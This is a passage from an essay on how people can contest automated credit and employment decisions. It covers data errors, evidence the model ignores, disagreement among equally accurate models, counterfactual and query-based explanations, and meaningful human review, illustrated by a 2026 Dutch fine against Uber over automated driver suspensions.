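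Not every error changes the result. If Ana had lived at her address for three years instead of two, her original score would have been −0.4 and the bank would still have refused her. She can find out whether an error matters only if someone reruns the model on the corrected record.

### Evidence the model never considered

Suppose instead that Ana did miss both payments, but only because she was in hospital, and that she has 20,000 euros in savings. The formula has no input for either fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the decision once someone took them into account. Their example is a student accused of cheating who shows her professor early drafts, handwritten notes and the version history of her essay.

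The argument for considering this evidence rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should be based on everything one knows. There is also a proof that the best possible model with extra features makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than the best possible model without them.

However, a loan officer reading a hospital letter will not predict repayment as well as the best possible model would. The bank has no formula for hospital stays, so he has to guess how much they matter, and applicants will send only evidence that favours them. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the result is often a negotiation in which the applicant must explain why the new facts change her chances of repaying. People who write good letters may do better than they should. The bank could limit this by publishing examples of evidence it accepts, and by tracking whether the people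 it approves on review repay their loans, which would show how good its reviewers' judgment is.

### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate overall give the same person different results. Developers make many choices when they train a model, some based on their knowledge of lending, some on convention, and some arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce equally accurate models that give Ana different results.

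Suppose her data are correct, and a is the share of all the models the bank's process could have produced that would grant her the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

chance that a model from this process misjudges Ana's data ≥ the smaller of a and 1 − a

Let a be the share of models that would grant the loan. Given the applicant's data and the bank's threshold, either granting or refusing is correct. If granting is correct, the models that refuse are wrong, a share of 1 − a, and if refusing is correct, the models that grant are wrong, a share of a. Nobody knows which case applies, but in both the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. If the bank trains ten such models and four would grant the loan, the estimated minimum chance of error is 40%.

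The bound assumes that Ana's recorded features are true, that the bank's model is a random draw from the process, and that there is no reason to think it is better than the other models. If the bank chose its model because it did best on new applicants, the last assumption is false.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 40% describes how the bank produces models, not this particular refusal. If refusing Ana is correct, this refusal is certainly right, and the errors are the approvals other models would have given her. Concluding that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong requires a further assumption, such as that each model's verdict on her is equally likely to be the correct one.

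Ten models also give only a rough estimate. If four out of ten approve her, the share among all possible models could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The estimate of the smaller share also tends to be too low. If exactly half of all models would approve her, samples of ten would put that share at 38% on average. The bank could easily train a thousand models for a formula like Ana's, but retraining a large model takes much more computing, and the bank would have to check each version for fairness.

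Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity as a ground for reversing a decision, but it seems a better ground for reviewing one. Six of the ten models still reject Ana, and a bank that approved everyone whom four of ten models accepted would in effect be lowering its threshold. The reviewer's next step should depend on why the models disagree. If their estimates of her chance of repaying all lie between 88% and 92%, she is a borderline case, and more modelling won't settle it. If they range from 60% to 99%, the models have little information about people like her, and other evidence could help a lot.

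The bank should therefore report the disagreement to the applicant. It should also draw the models at random before it looks at her file, so that it cannot pick a set that agrees with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this information, since it is a kind of explanation and the regulation's recitals call for minimising errors. That is doubtful, because the EU's highest court has required companies to explain the procedure they applied, which does not obviously include models they never used.

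### What counterfactuals can expose

Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination. If an employer's software would have offered a candidate an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote think he may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the interview. They disagree here with Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who want explanations to convey why a decision was made. The candidate can object if his race was enough to change the result, even if it wasn't the main reason for the rejection.

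The counterfactual is often only part of the case a person has to make. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test. To challenge the rejections, he would have needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his result but did not affect how well he could do the job.

Counterfactuals can also help people see that a general pattern doesn't fit them. In an imaginary example from the paper, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but it wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to work out which evidence to bring, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

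Nobody knows in advance which counterfactual a person will need. A black woman who is rejected might also fail as a white woman or as a black man but succeed as a white man, so an employer would have to test combinations as well as single changes. If each forbidden ground has one alternative, n grounds give 2ⁿ − 1 variations, which is 7 for three grounds and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote conclude that the effort required rises steeply. A computer can run 1,023 variations of one application quickly, so the greater burden may fall on the person who has to read the results.

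A more basic limit is that a counterfactual can change only the model's inputs. Ana's bank does not record whether applicants are immigrants, so no counterfactual can begin "if you were not an immigrant", even though the points for time at an address may count against immigrants.

### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose entries in her record to change, a limited number of times, and see what the system would have decided. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, mainly so that people can find out whether an error in their data affected the decision. Ana could remove the overdraft payment and see the refusal turn into an approval. A bank would also find it harder to mislead her by showing her only the counterfactuals that suit it.

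People who want to contest a decision may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own life well but doesn't know which details matter. A good doctor asks the right questions, and Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would have caseworkers do the same. This would make the proposal much more expensive.

Query access has three other costs:

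- **Gaming.** People who learn how a model works can change their records to get the result they want, and those who are already well off can usually do this more easily. How much this matters depends on the features. Ana can't invent a history of payments made on time to her own bank, but she could exaggerate her time at an address if nobody checked.
- **Copying.** Ana's formula contains four numbers, a starting score and three weights. If the system returns scores, four well-chosen queries are enough to work out all of them. A linear model with 300 features takes 301 queries, so 61 applicants with five queries each could copy it by pooling their answers. If the system answers only yes or no, copying takes far more queries.
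- **Leaks of personal data.** People may be able to infer sensitive information from a system's answers. The risk is plainest if the software responds with the most similar real customer who got a loan, because Ana might recognise her neighbour.

Limiting the number of queries reduces the risks of copying and leaks but makes it less likely that someone will find the error. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake. For a consumer loan, five yes-or-no answers about variations of the applicant's own record would reveal little about the model or other customers, and would be enough to test a suspected mistake. They would rarely be enough to uncover discrimination, but an auditor or regulator can do that by confidentially running as many tests as needed.

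### Would a justification be better?

Talia Gillis and Josh Simons argued in 2019 that institutions should have to justify their decision-making systems, and that giving isolated individuals technical explanations of models is a poor way to hold institutions accountable. Górski makes a related argument about credit, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give legal reasons, which they can challenge on appeal, rather than describe the firing of her neurons or the wandering of her thoughts. On this view, a list of model weights is like a brain scan of the judge, and giving it to a consumer produces a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank complies on paper and the consumer gains nothing.

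This is persuasive when someone objects to a rule, such as a bank awarding points for how long she has lived at an address, because she can't dispute the rule without knowing the bank's reason for it.

The argument is less persuasive about errors in a particular case. A bank could show that its model is accurate and fair on average, and still have refused Ana because of an overdraft by someone with the same name. Górski partly avoids this objection, because the justification he wants includes the facts of the case. But those must be the facts the model used, or Ana would appeal on the wrong issue. The comparison with a judge's written reasons is imperfect because those reasons are binding, in that a higher court can overturn the judgment if they fail. A bank whose stated reason turned out to be false could simply offer another.

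The danger grows when software writes the justification. Górski suggests that language models could turn a credit file and the output of explanation software into a readable argument, with a layer of fixed rules to keep them from making things up. Before using such a tool, a bank could ask it to justify both approving and refusing the same application. If both arguments are equally convincing, the applicant learns little from either. A justification of this kind is therefore best used to supplement a faithful explanation.

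### What makes human review real

Someone must be able to act on the evidence a person presents. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros because software had blocked drivers' accounts without a human decision. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, confirms the amount and describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds: the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and its duty to inform people when a company collects their data.

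The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The Dutch regulator also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals, says the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and is appealing. It points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company says it ended the policies long ago and now has human reviews and a way for drivers to appeal.

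The fine may be overturned on appeal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis that found close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines annulled or under challenge. The authority's reasoning still helps decide when a review should take place. A driver loses income from the moment software blocks the account, so even a successful appeal comes too late unless the company pays for the lost days. A person should review decisions like this before they take effect, whereas Ana's loan can usually wait a week for a review.

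Adding a human reviewer is not enough either. In an earlier case about drivers Uber had dismissed, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the company's human review merely symbolic, according to *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* (2023). A lower court imposed the 584,000 euros in penalty payments because Uber had not obeyed an order to explain its automated decisions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* adds that the sum was rising by 4,000 euros a day.

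PPC Land reports that in draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority said reviewers must have real power to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. To use that power in practice, reviewers need the original records as well as the score, enough time to read them, and managers who won't hold reversals against them. A reviewer who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

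An institution can test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors, such as a missed payment by someone else with the same name, into their normal work and counting how many they catch. It can also compare how often reviewers reverse decisions with the error rate found in a random audit. If 5% of all refusals are wrong, and people who complain are at least as likely as others to have been wrongly refused, the chance that 100 complaints would include no justified one is less than 1%. A bank that has rejected 100 complaints in a row should check whether its reviewers are missing errors before it concludes that its model is accurate.

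People also have to know that they can ask. PPC Land mentions a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to have a human step in. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would change Article 22, which contains this right, from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions.

### The steps of a working appeal

A bank could handle Ana's complaint like this:

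1. The refusal letter lists every fact the bank used, as Ana's did, and tells her how to reach someone who can change the decision.
2. Ana says in her own words what is wrong. "I have never had an overdraft" is enough to start a review. She doesn't have to cite a law or prove her case at this stage.
3. The bank checks the disputed fact against the original documents. If it cannot show that the account is hers, it removes the missed payment.
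4. It reruns the model on the corrected record. Her score is now +0.1, so it grants the loan on the original terms, without a new application. It also sends the correction to any credit bureau that received the false entry.
5. If the data were right after all, Ana can try a few changes to her record, with help from an adviser if she wants it. The bank tells her how many equally good models would have approved her.
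6. A reviewer who had no part in the refusal considers any new evidence, such as her savings or the hospital letter. He can approve the loan himself, and nobody sets him a quota.
7. The bank answers each of her points in writing by a fixed date. If it still refuses, it gives its reasons and names the regulator and the court she can turn to.
8. Staff look for other customers with the same problem. If the bank matched the overdraft to Ana by name alone, it has probably done so to other people, and most of them will not have complained.
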